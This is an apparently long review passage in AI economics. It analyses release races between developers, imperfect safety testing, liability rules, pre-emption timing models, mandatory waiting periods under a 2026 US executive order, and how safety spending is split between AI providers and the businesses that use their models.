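*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict, even if nothing else connects them. This matters less for the release game than for policy, because the firms care only about how often both models are safe, whatever the reason. But if models fail together because some safety problems are hard for everyone, funding more varied designs will not reduce ρ by much.

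### Waiting for the rival to go first

When tests are imperfect, a firm can learn about its own model from a rival's release. Suppose a firm's tests catch 90% of unsafe models, and a clean result lowers the chance that its model is unsafe from 30% to 4%. If the rival's model then causes an accident, that chance rises to 16% if ρ is 0.5 and to 57% if ρ is 0.9. With L at 3, selling is worthwhile only if the chance is below 25%, so the firm releases its model in the first case and cancels the release in the second.

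A firm that can learn this much from its rival may prefer to let the rival take the risk. Take a case in which ρ is 1, L is 4, the tests catch 70% of unsafe models, and the first-mover advantage is smaller, with k at 0.6. The values of λ and δ are still 0.3 and 1. The firms' profits are then:

| First-period choices | Profit |
|---|---|
| Both release | 0.10 each |
| Both test | 0.04 each |
| One releases, one tests | −0.08 and 0.28 |

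The firm that waits for the other earns 0.28 because it enters only after its rival has proved the technology safe, while the firm that goes first makes a loss. Each firm therefore waits regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both earn 0.04, less than half of what they would earn if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

This failure makes an accident less likely. The chance of an accident is 30% if either firm releases early. It is 15% if both wait, because an accident then happens only when the models are unsafe and at least one firm's tests miss the problem. The firms lose a period of sales. Someone who cares only about preventing accidents would welcome the delay, but a hospital that needed the product would not.

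Choi and colleagues also found that firms can wait too long when their risks are unrelated. A rival's accident then gives a firm no information about its own model, but it removes the rival from the market. If accidents are likely and the first-mover advantage is small, a firm may delay release in the hope of having the market to itself in the second period.

k and λ largely determine which of the two failures occurs. For their most general results, Choi and colleagues set L and δ to 1 and assume that firms settle on the more profitable equilibrium when there are two. If a model has a 60% chance of being unsafe, a race can occur when k is above 0.75, and insufficient entry can occur when k is lower. Above a 73% chance, neither failure occurs, because no firm releases early and that maximizes combined profit. These risks are high because a firm in this version loses only one period's profit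 in an accident, so it releases at once unless an accident is more likely than not.

### Why better testing can help or hurt

It seems natural that better tests would reduce the danger of a race, but the effect has no single direction. In the earlier example with L at 3, k at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, the outcome changes with accuracy as follows:

| Unsafe models caught | Profit if both release | Profit if both test | What the firms do |
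|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 each | 0.26 each | Both release |
| 90% | 0.30 each | 0.33 each | Both release |
| 100% | 0.30 each | 0.40 each | Either both release or both test |

When tests catch 80% of unsafe models, both firms release early. This also maximises their combined profit, because the tests miss too much to be worth the lost sales. At 90%, both firms would be better off if they both tested, but each still gains by releasing first. Better tests therefore turn early release into a race to the bottom, even though neither firm has changed its behaviour. Waiting becomes an equilibrium only when the tests catch about 97% of unsafe models.

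In this example, better tests never make a firm more eager to release early. They make waiting more valuable, but waiting becomes better for the two firms together before it becomes valuable enough to stop each firm from going first. The number of races to the bottom could therefore rise without early releases becoming more common. For a government that wants fewer accidents, the number of early releases and how often they cause harm are more useful measures than the number of races.

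A single firm with the same λ, L and δ would test first if the tests caught more than 78% of unsafe models. Choi and colleagues found that when δ is 1, tests that catch less than half of unsafe models are never worth waiting for, whatever the risk or the liability, so the firm would either release the model at once or abandon it.

### A liability rule for release dates

Courts and legislatures can influence release dates by changing L. Let D be the harm that an unsafe model does to society, including the part the firm pays for, and let C be the benefit that consumers get from a safe model on top of what they pay. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm chooses the best date for society if

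L = D/(1 + C)

A safe model is worth 1 to the firm and 1 + C to society, while an unsafe one causes a loss of L to the firm and D to society. If D = (1 + C)L, every plan is worth (1 + C) times as much to society as to the firm, so the same plan is best for both.

The rule usually makes the firm pay for less than the whole harm. For example, if C is 1 and D is 6, then L should be 3. A firm that had to pay all 6 while collecting only half the benefit would be too cautious. With perfect tests, it would release immediately only if the risk λ was below 14%, even though immediate release would be best for society at any risk below 25%.

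The rule also works for two firms that coordinate, but it does not stop them from racing. In the first example L was 3, and with perfect tests and ρ at 0.9 both firms released early, although waiting would have been better for society. Both would wait only if L were above 3.69. That threshold depends on how many customers an early release wins (k) and how closely the two firms' risks are linked (ρ), so a court would have to know both. With imperfect tests, the higher liability could also keep a tested model off the market when its release would benefit society.

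The firm and the government may also disagree about λ. Suppose the government puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 30% and the developer puts it at 20%. With L at 3, the developer calculates E as 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20 and releases at once. Only a liability above 4 would make it wait. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that taxes designed to make developers pay for social harm fall short when beliefs differ in this way, because the regulator cannot observe what each developer believes. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release immediately or must run a controlled trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the system.

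L may also be impossible to collect after a catastrophe. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, and if D is large enough, D/(1 + C) will exceed that amount. The firm then behaves as if L were lower than the rule requires, even if the law sets it at that level.

Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and making AI systems less alike, for example by supporting open-weight models and giving university researchers more computing power. Open-weight models give customers an alternative to the early firm, which lowers k, but if many companies build on the same one, their risks become more closely linked and ρ rises. Since k has more influence on G, supporting open-weight models might still reduce the danger of a race. Choi and colleagues accept that governments may have little control over either parameter and see this as a reason to regulate releases directly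 according to risk, as the EU's AI Act does.

### What the forecast assumes about accidents and prices

The forecast that both firms will release early depends on how they share liability. When both are selling, each has half the market and pays only L/2 if its model is unsafe. Halving the liability is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It is less reasonable for a model that escapes its developer's control or helps a terrorist, since one copy might be enough to cause the harm.

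Suppose instead that a firm with an unsafe model loses the full L however many customers it has. In the example with perfect tests, a firm whose rival releases early now expects to lose 0.55 in the first period if it does the same, instead of 0.10, and no head start in that example is worth that much. Only one firm releases early at ρ = 0.9, and neither does at ρ = 0.5. Early releases become substitutes instead of complements, and the fear of missing out disappears. The game therefore describes everyday harms better than the catastrophes that Polborn, Gan and others study, where an accident at one firm also hurts its rivals.

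Price competition also weakens the race, because a head start is worth less when the market it leads to is less profitable. In the main version of the game, competition does not lower prices, so two firms divide the profit that one would have earned. Choi and colleagues also consider a version in which each customer becomes less profitable when both firms are selling. In the example with perfect tests and ρ at 0.9, if profit per customer falls by 10%, there is a second equilibrium in which both firms wait. If it falls by 20%, both wait.

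Choi and colleagues find that when tests are imperfect, a small fall in profit can still widen the range of conditions that produce a race. The fall makes each firm less eager to release first, but it can strengthen the case for waiting together by more. As in the table on testing, early release becomes less attractive, but the gap between what the firms do and what would be best for them grows.

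### Withdrawing a model and learning from its use

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model before it does any harm in the second period. That is plausible for a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot recall the copies.

The outcome then depends on who pays for the later harm. If the developer remains liable, releasing early adds at least 0.45 to its expected costs in the example. This is more than twice the gain from going first, so both firms wait. If the developer's liability ends when it stops distributing the model, it has the same reasons to release early as before, while the harm continues. The liability rule would then have to include the later harm in D.

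Economists have also found that how quickly society should adopt AI depends on whether adoption can be undone. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns by waiting whether a technology is harmful, and that some industries cannot stop using it once they start. They conclude that adoption should begin slowly, and that private firms adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. In their numerical examples, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 to 60 years.

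Joshua Gans (not the Gan of the takeoff model) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that faster adoption is better if only real use reveals harm and adoption can be undone. If adoption is permanent, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should slow down, and one who is moderately pessimistic may want to try it on a small scale. In the release game, tests reveal some faults and use reveals the rest, so whether waiting is wise depends on how much developers can find out before anyone uses a model.

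### Two periods and two choices

A real test might last six months, followed by two years of sales. If profits arrive evenly and the early firm keeps its larger share throughout, δ is about 4 instead of 1. With perfect tests and ρ at 0.5, G rises from 0.179 to 0.714. Both firms then release early even with L at 4, where they waited before. But if the early firm's advantage lasts only the first six months of sales, G falls back to 0.179 and both wait again. Since developers replace their models often, the duration of a lead may matter as much as its size.

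With a long second period (δ = 2) and tests that catch half of all unsafe models, Choi and colleagues find that greater harm strengthens the social case for early release. An unsafe model released early does its damage in the first period, while one that passes its tests does its damage in the second, which counts double. This result comes from ending the game after two periods. If the second period were a series of shorter ones, the firm could withdraw the model after the first accident, whether it had released it early or after testing.

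More periods would also let firms respond to each other repeatedly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously and find a similar pattern. Racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria at intermediate risk, and holding back is the only equilibrium at high risk. The pattern therefore does not depend on having exactly two dates, although the thresholds do.

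Developers can also release a model to only some users at first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a developer that gives a new model to defenders, such as security teams, before attackers can use it. If both sides receive it together, the defenders may gain nothing, because the attackers improve as well. A head start protects the defenders but delays the general release. In the game between two firms, a limited release of this kind could reveal some faults and win some early customers while exposing fewer people to harm. If the game included this option, firms that race when they can only release or wait might both choose the limited release.

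## Pre-emption and required waiting periods

A developer can release a model on any day, not just in one of two periods. Economists study this kind of timing choice with a pre-emption game, in which a firm that moves slightly earlier than its rival makes a lasting gain.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, developed the standard model of pre-emption. Two firms can adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Both would like to wait for a lower cost, but the first to adopt has an advantage until the other adopts too. If leading is more profitable than following at a given date, each firm tries to adopt just before the other, which pushes adoption earlier. If following is more profitable, neither wants to adopt first. The first adoption therefore happens when leading and following are equally profitable.

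With two firms, the threat of pre-emption removes the entire profit advantage of adopting first. Fudenberg and Tirole show that this result does not generally hold with more than two firms. They also find that if adopting first brings only a small gain, both firms may adopt late, at the same time.

### When the first model comes out

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this game to two AI developers. A model's quality after development time t is 1 − e^(−t), so it reaches 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.86 after two. With a discount rate of 0.1, a developer earns

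market share × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

A lone developer waits until quality growth slows to 10% per unit of time, at t = 2.40. Quality is then 0.91, and the release is worth 0.715.

With two developers, the first to release takes a fixed share of the market, here 60%. The other can no longer be pre-empted, so it also waits until 2.40 and earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. The leader earns the same amount if it releases at 0.72. Both developers would rather follow before that date and lead after it.

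| Leader's market share | First release | Quality at first release | Profit of each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.358 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.322 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 |

Raising the leader's share from 50% to 55% more than halves the development time of the first model.

These market shares depend only on who releases first. A follower with a quality of 0.91 still gets 40% against a leader with a quality of 0.51. If customers switched to the better model, the follower would earn more and the first release would come later.

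The leader also keeps its 60% even if the rival releases a day later, which rules out the outcome Fudenberg and Tirole found, in which both firms adopt late and at the same time. Two developers that planned to release together at 2.40 would earn 0.358 each, but either could earn 0.429 by releasing just before the other. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, a lead lasts only until the rival adopts, so it may not be worth taking.

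Qi also finds that more developers bring the first release forward. But the date depends only on the ratio of the leader's share to each follower's. Adding a third developer moves the first release from 0.72 to 0.28 if the leader still gets 60% and the other two split the rest. The release stays at 0.72 if the leader gets 43% and the followers 29% each, because the ratio is then the same as with two developers.

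### One leader and one follower

The payoffs don't support Qi's conclusion that both developers release at the pre-emption date. If both released at 0.72, they would split the market and earn 0.238 each, while either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.40. One of Qi's own lemmas rules out a simultaneous release before 2.40, and the calculation of the pre-emption date assumes that the follower waits until then. Qi mentions in the appendix that the developers randomise to deal with the simultaneous case, but randomising would only determine which of them leads.

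Correcting the mistake reverses one of Qi's predictions. Qi expects major releases to cluster and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about two weeks, as the most striking confirmation. In the corrected equilibrium, the second release comes 1.68 units of time after the first, or about 20 months if the discount rate is 10% a year. The November cluster therefore counts against this version of the game.

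Competition also does less damage than Qi calculates. Qi measures welfare as the value of both models minus the harm they cause, and that harm falls as quality rises. When the leader's share is 70%, the best possible welfare is 0.705, and Qi calculates −0.587 without regulation. If the follower waits until 2.40, the same formula gives 0.06, so the loss from competition is about half as large.

### A minimum standard can be too weak

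A minimum quality standard bans the release of any model below a set quality. In Qi's example, the best standard is 0.93, which a model reaches at time 2.64. Both developers want to release by then, so they release as soon as the rule allows. A tax equal to the harm works less well because it delays the first release only from time 0.38 to 0.78. Recalculating the payoffs gives the same results.

Qi also claims that any standard between the unregulated quality and the best one improves welfare, but this fails once the follower's behaviour is corrected. With a leader's share of 70% and no standard, one developer releases at a quality of 0.32 and the other at 0.91. If the government sets a standard of 0.47, a developer whose rival releases at that standard earns 0.220 by releasing at the same time and 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. Both therefore release at 0.47. Welfare falls from 0.06 to −0.09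 because the second model becomes much worse, although the first improves. Standards above about 0.52 raise welfare again.

### What a waiting period changes

Qi claims that a required waiting period makes models worse. Under this rule, a developer announces that its model is finished, stops improving it, and releases it after a fixed delay. Qi argues that developers announce earlier to keep their place in the race, so they freeze their models at a lower quality.

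A required waiting period reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the date at which they are equal. A wait of half a unit of time multiplies both payoffs by e^(−0.05), a reduction of about 5%. Developers still stop work at 0.72, and the first model comes out at 1.22 with its quality unchanged at 0.51.

Qi's proof nearly reaches this result. Qi divides both sides by the common factor and gets the original condition for the announcement date. That condition puts the announcement at the old release date, but Qi then subtracts the length of the delay from that date.

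Subtracting the waiting period from the release date would give the right announcement date if developers could keep improving their models during the wait. Payoffs would then depend only on the release date, which would stay at 0.72, so developers would announce at 0.22 and quality would still be 0.51. Qi instead expects the release to move to 1.22 in this case, with better quality.

| Rule, with a delay of 0.5 | Announcement | First release | Quality |
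|---|---|---|---|
| Model frozen, from the payoffs | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Model frozen, Qi's claim | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Model keeps improving, from the payoffs | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Model keeps improving, Qi's claim | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

If work continues during the required waiting period, only a period longer than 0.72 postpones the first release, because developers can't announce before they start. The waiting period then works like a minimum development time.

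Qi's claim about frozen models holds if we also assume that buyers pay as if the model had kept improving until its release. Developers would then race over release dates as before, announce at 0.22, and sell a model with a true quality of 0.20. Buyers could overpay in this way when they can't see a model's safety faults. For example, a developer might spend the wait improving the app around the model, which attracts customers, while the model itself stays as unsafe as it was when announced.

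A weaker assumption shifts the results in the same direction but by much less. If the leader could earn money from its announcement onwards while the follower had to wait for its release, the first announcement would move from 0.72 to 0.66 and quality would fall from 0.51 to 0.48.

### A catastrophe that hits both sides

A shared cost can have no effect on the timing decision, even when it is enormous. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models a race between two countries, such as the United States and China, to deploy artificial general intelligence. In standard investment theory, uncertainty is a reason to delay an irreversible decision. Tan tries to explain why countries would hurry despite the risk of a global catastrophe.

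Suppose safe AGI is worth 100, and the country that deploys it first gets 90% of that. Deployment costs 10 and is safe with a probability of 80%. If it isn't safe, each country loses 500, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: 72 − 100 − 10 = −38
- Follower: 8 − 100 = −92

The expected loss from a catastrophe, the 100 subtracted on both lines, cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever the prize is above 15.6, and this threshold would be the same if the loss from a catastrophe were 5,000. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 153. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region.

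The comparison assumes that if one country holds back, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get zero, and a country that deployed alone would expect to lose 38. Mutual restraint is therefore also an equilibrium in this example, as long as neither country expects the prize to grow beyond 153. If both are sure that it will, each has a reason to deploy just before the other, and the race starts again at a much lower prize. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but whether they fail depends on how the countries expect the prize to grow.

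Tan also argues that a smaller disaster would not slow the race if it only convinced countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But it might also lower their estimate of the chance of success. If that estimate fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold for leading would double to 31.

The pre-emption problem gets worse when a country believes its own AI is safer. In the example, a country that thinks its system is more than two percentage points safer than its rival's would rather lead even if there were no prize. This motive grows stronger the more the country fears a catastrophe.

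### Why private liability gives a reason to wait

Liability that only the leader pays does not cancel out, because a country or firm can avoid it by waiting. Tan suggests collecting it through strict liability, catastrophe bonds or money held in escrow. The suicide region disappears only if the threshold for leading rises from 15.6 to 153.

Tan's formula for the necessary liability gives 12 in this example, which would raise the threshold only to 19. Solving Tan's own equations for the two thresholds gives a liability of 439, or 88% of the 500 that each side loses in a catastrophe. If the leader took the whole prize, the necessary liability would be the full 500, but Tan's formula would give zero.

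A liability of 439 is more than four times the prize, so the leader could not pay it from its winnings. Escrow would solve this only if the leader could raise the money in advance. It is also unclear who would make the leader pay, because Tan's players are countries, not firms that answer to courts and regulators.

Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to race, and Tan proposes a treaty that would give the follower part of the gains. In the example, the follower would need about 48% of the prize for the suicide region to disappear. If the follower received 40%, the leader would still deploy at a prize of 63, even though deployment would have a positive expected payoff only for prizes above 229.

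### The American framework of June 2026

The United States has moved towards a review period before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, which called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. By its terms, the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

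The 30 days are therefore an upper limit on early access, not a minimum wait, and the order does not stop a developer from improving its model in the meantime. The pre-emption game predicts that developers would submit models earlier and release them on the same date as before. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that in August officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible (Coleman, 2026). Even if a developer had to freeze its model at that point, it would lose little development time.

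Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the government had still not published the framework in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The government had already gone beyond voluntary access in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after the order. Anthropic took both offline for all users and restored global access to Fable 5 after 19 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

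OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The preview began on 26 June, and the government approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, regardless of the order's wording.

OpenAI's case is closer to one in which a developer has finished a model and is waiting to release it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a 30-day delay reduces the value of a release to the developer by only 0.8%. The loss is larger if the model will soon be out of date. A model that would sell for six months before being replaced loses a sixth of its sales if it comes out a month late and its replacement still arrives on schedule.

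Losing the lead reduces a developer's profits far more than delay alone. In the game where the leader gets a 60% share, a developer that falls behind its rival because of a review gets 40%, a third less. A government that can choose how long each company waits therefore affects profits more by changing the order of releases than by delaying them. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process has operated without published criteria or defined timelines.

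Some competitors face no review. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* reports that the White House told companies in August that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, including those from China. Suppose one of two equally fast developers has to wait 30 days with a frozen model and the other is exempt. With time measured in years, the developer under review isn't willing to lead until 0.80. The exempt developer therefore takes the lead, but it can wait until just before that date instead of releasing at 0.72, which raises its quality from 0.51 to 0.55. If the exempt developer is several months behind, a 30-day wait for its rival is unlikely to change who leads.

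### Using the wait to learn something

Nobody learns anything about the model during Qi's waiting period, whereas the two-stage policy of Guerreiro and colleagues lets the regulator require a controlled trial to learn about the model before deciding on release. If a 30-day trial costs 0.8% of a model's value, it is worthwhile when it reduces expected harm by more than that amount.

The American framework includes only part of this design. The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a review might miss other dangers. The order also creates no power to withdraw a model that does badly, although the Commerce Department found such a power in export controls. The government's capacity for testing is also limited. The Commerce Department's centre for assessing AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,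 and had no permanent leader in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough on its own. If testing is cheap, combining it with liability for harm comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the damage. Liability gives developers a reason to act on the test results. The June order includes early access for the government but no new liability for developers.

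## Business customers who bear the cost of accidents

A developer that pays nothing for accidents can still profit from preventing them if its customers bear the cost. Suppose a travel agency's AI chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, so it would pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. Tsoy's model, in which one provider sells AI access to n competing agencies, builds on this idea and is the best theoretical case that competition can raise safety spending.

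Here a safer firm gains customers, because accidents add to a firm's costs and a firm with lower costs sells more. In the first example of two firms choosing how safe to be, a safer firm lost customers.

### Four stages and a cost curve

The model's four stages, in order, are the provider's safety training, bargaining over fees, the agencies' further safety training on their own data, and sales. The last stage uses the same price formula as the market for tokens, with agencies in place of developers, so g again measures how alike their products are. Apart from the fee, each sale costs an agency

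a + b/S^β

S is the amount of safety data behind the agency's version of the model, and b is the cost of preventable accidents per sale when S is 1. The exponent β sets how quickly these accidents fall as data increases. If β is 1, doubling the data halves them. The constant a covers all other costs, including accidents that no amount of training would prevent. Tsoy takes the shape of this curve from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more data.

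Data from both the provider and the agency counts towards S, but the provider's data is less relevant to travel. In the example below, 100 batches from the provider add as much to S as 10 from an agency. But the provider's data improves the model for every agency.

An agency adds data until the next batch costs as much as the accidents it would prevent. Let λ be the price of a batch, and let A be the rate at which an agency's profit rises as its cost per sale falls. The agency then wants a safety level of

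S* = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

It therefore wants more safety when accidents are expensive and less when data is expensive. Competition affects the result through A.

### Rivals buy more safety than they would together

In an example with invented numbers, two agencies have nearly identical products (g = 0.9) and 30,000 customers. If one agency lowers its cost per sale by 0.01, it sells 188 more bookings and its rival sells 85 fewer. If both lower their costs by 0.01, each sells only 103 more.

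An agency that decides alone counts all 188 bookings, including the 85 it takes from its rival. Agencies that coordinated their safety work would count only 103, because customers who move from one to the other add nothing to their combined profit. The incentive to invest is therefore larger under competition by a factor of

(2 + g(n − 2))/(2 − g)

which is 1.82 here. With β at 1, safety data rises with the square root of the incentive, so the competing agencies use about 35% more than the joint-profit benchmark. They have about 26% fewer preventable accidents per booking.

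In this benchmark, the agencies coordinate their safety but still compete for sales. If they also coordinated their sales, they would want somewhat more safety, and the competing agencies' level of safety would be 28% higher than theirs.

### More agencies, less safety at each

Safety training costs the same however many bookings benefit from it. When more agencies share the market, each sells less and has less reason to pay for training. The next table shows the safety level that each agency wants with g at 0.5, b at 0.01, λ at 1 and other costs of 0.20 per sale:

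| Agencies | Competing | Joint-profit benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 15% |
| 4 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 41% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 83% |

Going from two agencies to four lowers the safety level each one wants by 12.5%, even though competition among four raises that level further above the benchmark. Competition therefore makes these agencies safer than they would be if they coordinated, but less safe than they would be in a market with fewer agencies.

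Entry also increases total sales, by 43% in this case. If agencies train their models only to the level they want, four agencies together have 63% more preventable accidents than two.

Making the agencies' products more alike has a smaller effect, and its direction varies. With two agencies, the level falls from 11.0 when their products have nothing in common to 10.1 when g is two-thirds, then rises slightly to 10.2 at 0.9. Similar products lower profits, which discourages investment, but they also make it easier to win a rival's customers.

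Tsoy also calculates the level that is best for the provider, the agencies and consumers combined. Competing agencies want more than this if g²(n − 1) + g is above 2, which requires at least eight agencies when g is 0.5. The calculation leaves out harm to consumers that no agency pays for, so it does not show that the agencies are too careful. Including that harm raises the best level if training can prevent most of it. Otherwise the best level can fall, because safer agencies sell more and expose more people to the accidents that remain.

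### What the provider is paid for

The provider does its safety work before it negotiates fees. With equal bargaining power, it receives half of what the work is worth to the agencies but pays the whole cost. The agencies would pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates separately after the model has been built. The provider may therefore do too little safety work.

Suppose the provider's data costs a tenth as much per batch as an agency's. The contributions to S are then:

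| Agencies | Level each agency wants | From the provider | From each agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 |

The provider contributes more as the number of agencies grows, because it earns a higher fee from each of them for the same data. This is why total safety first falls and then rises as agencies enter.

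With two agencies, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but does not reduce safety. If the provider contributed 10 instead of 5, total spending on safety data would fall by about a fifth and S would still be 10.1. Underinvestment reduces safety only when the provider supplies all the safety data. For example, if its data cost a twenty-fifth as much as an agency's, it would contribute 10.9 to two agencies, although 12.4 would maximise combined profit.

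With eight agencies, the provider does more than would maximize combined profit (10.2 instead of 8.6). Each agency pays partly to avoid falling behind its rivals, and the provider collects some of that money.

The table assumes that agencies pay a flat subscription on top of the provider's running costs. A per-token fee makes every booking more expensive to serve, so an agency that pays more also loses customers to its rivals. With eight agencies, an agency loses 1.21 in profit for each 1.00 that the provider collects through a per-token fee. The agencies therefore agree to pay less, the provider gains less from safety, and S falls from 10.2 to 9.6. With two agencies, S stays at 10.1 because the agencies make up the difference themselves.

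Actual market fees look more like the second type. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes providers that charge by volume both for using a model and for fine-tuning it (training it further on a customer's data). The fine-tuning charge raises the price of an agency's own safety work. In the formula with β at 1, a 20% higher price lowers the level an agency wants by 9%.

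The provider's incentive to improve safety also depends on being able to charge more for a safer model. Demirer and colleagues found that developers of closed models often priced a new version the same as the old one. A provider that keeps its fees fixed can gain from safety only by attracting or keeping customers, and that motive is weak when there is only one provider.

### Fines, audits and subsidies

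Governments could raise the cost of accidents, set minimum standards or pay for safety data. With flat fees, the same example gives these values of S:

| Policy | Two agencies | Eight agencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Fines that double the cost of preventable accidents | 14.3 | 12.8 |
| Agencies must reach 9 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Agencies must reach 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Provider must contribute 8 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
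| Agencies' data at half price | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| Provider's data at half price | 10.1 | 12.8 |

Fines work in both markets as long as training can prevent the accidents. A fine for accidents that nobody can prevent raises *a* instead of *b*. The agencies then sell less, so they have less reason to invest in safety.

A minimum standard has no effect unless it exceeds the existing level, in which case it raises S and never reduces the provider's contribution. With eight agencies, a standard of 12 leads the provider to raise its contribution from 10.2 to 12, because otherwise the agencies would have to make up the difference and would pay less for access.

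An audit of the provider's model raises safety only if it requires more safety than the agencies would have reached without it. With two agencies, requiring the provider to contribute 8 only leads the agencies to contribute less.

A subsidy can fail in the same way. With two agencies, halving the price of the provider's data leads the provider to double its contribution from 5 to 10, but each agency cuts its own from 5.1 to 0.1. The subsidy has to go to the side that decides the final level, which is the agencies when there are two of them and the provider when there are eight.

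Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and warns that strict rules reduce profits. Agencies might then not use AI, or the provider might leave the market. Subsidies avoid this problem but require public money. The government could recover some of it by taxing the companies that benefit.

Moving liability from the agencies to the provider has no effect on safety if total liability stays the same. The provider raises its fees to cover the accidents, and the agencies pay that much less in penalties. This result comes from a version of the model in which the two sides also negotiate over the agencies' safety training. It applies only to safety spending, because the model doesn't include a release date.

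### Why weak standards backfire in another model

A weak standard is harmless in Tsoy's model, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard can make products less safe than no standard.

In the simplest model, a provider brings a product to some level of safety, and a specialist firm, such as the maker of a medical chatbot, can then raise it. Buyers pay for safety, so revenue equals the final safety level. The firms agree how to split the revenue before either starts work. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, each firm adds 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.50, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

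Suppose the government requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, slightly below its current level. The provider can then contribute nothing to safety and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and the product becomes slightly less safe. With this split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter.

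Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split that gives both firms a share, some standard backfires. They find the same effect in simulations where buyers also pay for performance.

Setting standards for both firms can make both better off. If the standards require 0.50 from the provider and 1.00 from the specialist, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Neither firm would do this extra work without a rule, because each would pay the full cost of its own work and receive only half of the added revenue.

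Tsoy attributes the difference between the models to the shape of the cost curve and to the earlier model's lack of competition and detailed fee bargaining. The lack of competition can't be the reason, because a weak standard is harmless in Tsoy's model even when the agencies hardly compete.

Part of the reason is that, without a standard, the specialist in the model of Laufer and colleagues adds 0.25 to safety whatever the provider does, so a provider that cuts back gets a less safe product and less revenue. A standard protects the provider from this loss by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. The agencies in Tsoy's model make up the shortfall without being required to, up to the level of safety they want, so a standard below that level gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

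The timing of the fee matters even more. If the two firms fix the split in advance, the provider pays none of the specialist's extra costs, but if they negotiate later, a specialist with more work to do pays less for the model. If the costs and revenue are the same as in the example above, but the provider does its work first and the firms then negotiate a flat fee worth half of the joint gain, the specialist adds 0.50 and the provider 0.25. Any standard below 0.75 then has no effect. Conversely, if Tsoy's provider and agencies agreed in advance to share revenue, a weak standard could backfire whenever the provider did all the safety work.

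A business that buys access at a posted price can try the AI before it pays, which is closer to the timing in Tsoy's model. A long partnership with an agreed revenue share is closer to the other model. The warning about weak standards therefore applies more to partnerships than to ordinary customers.

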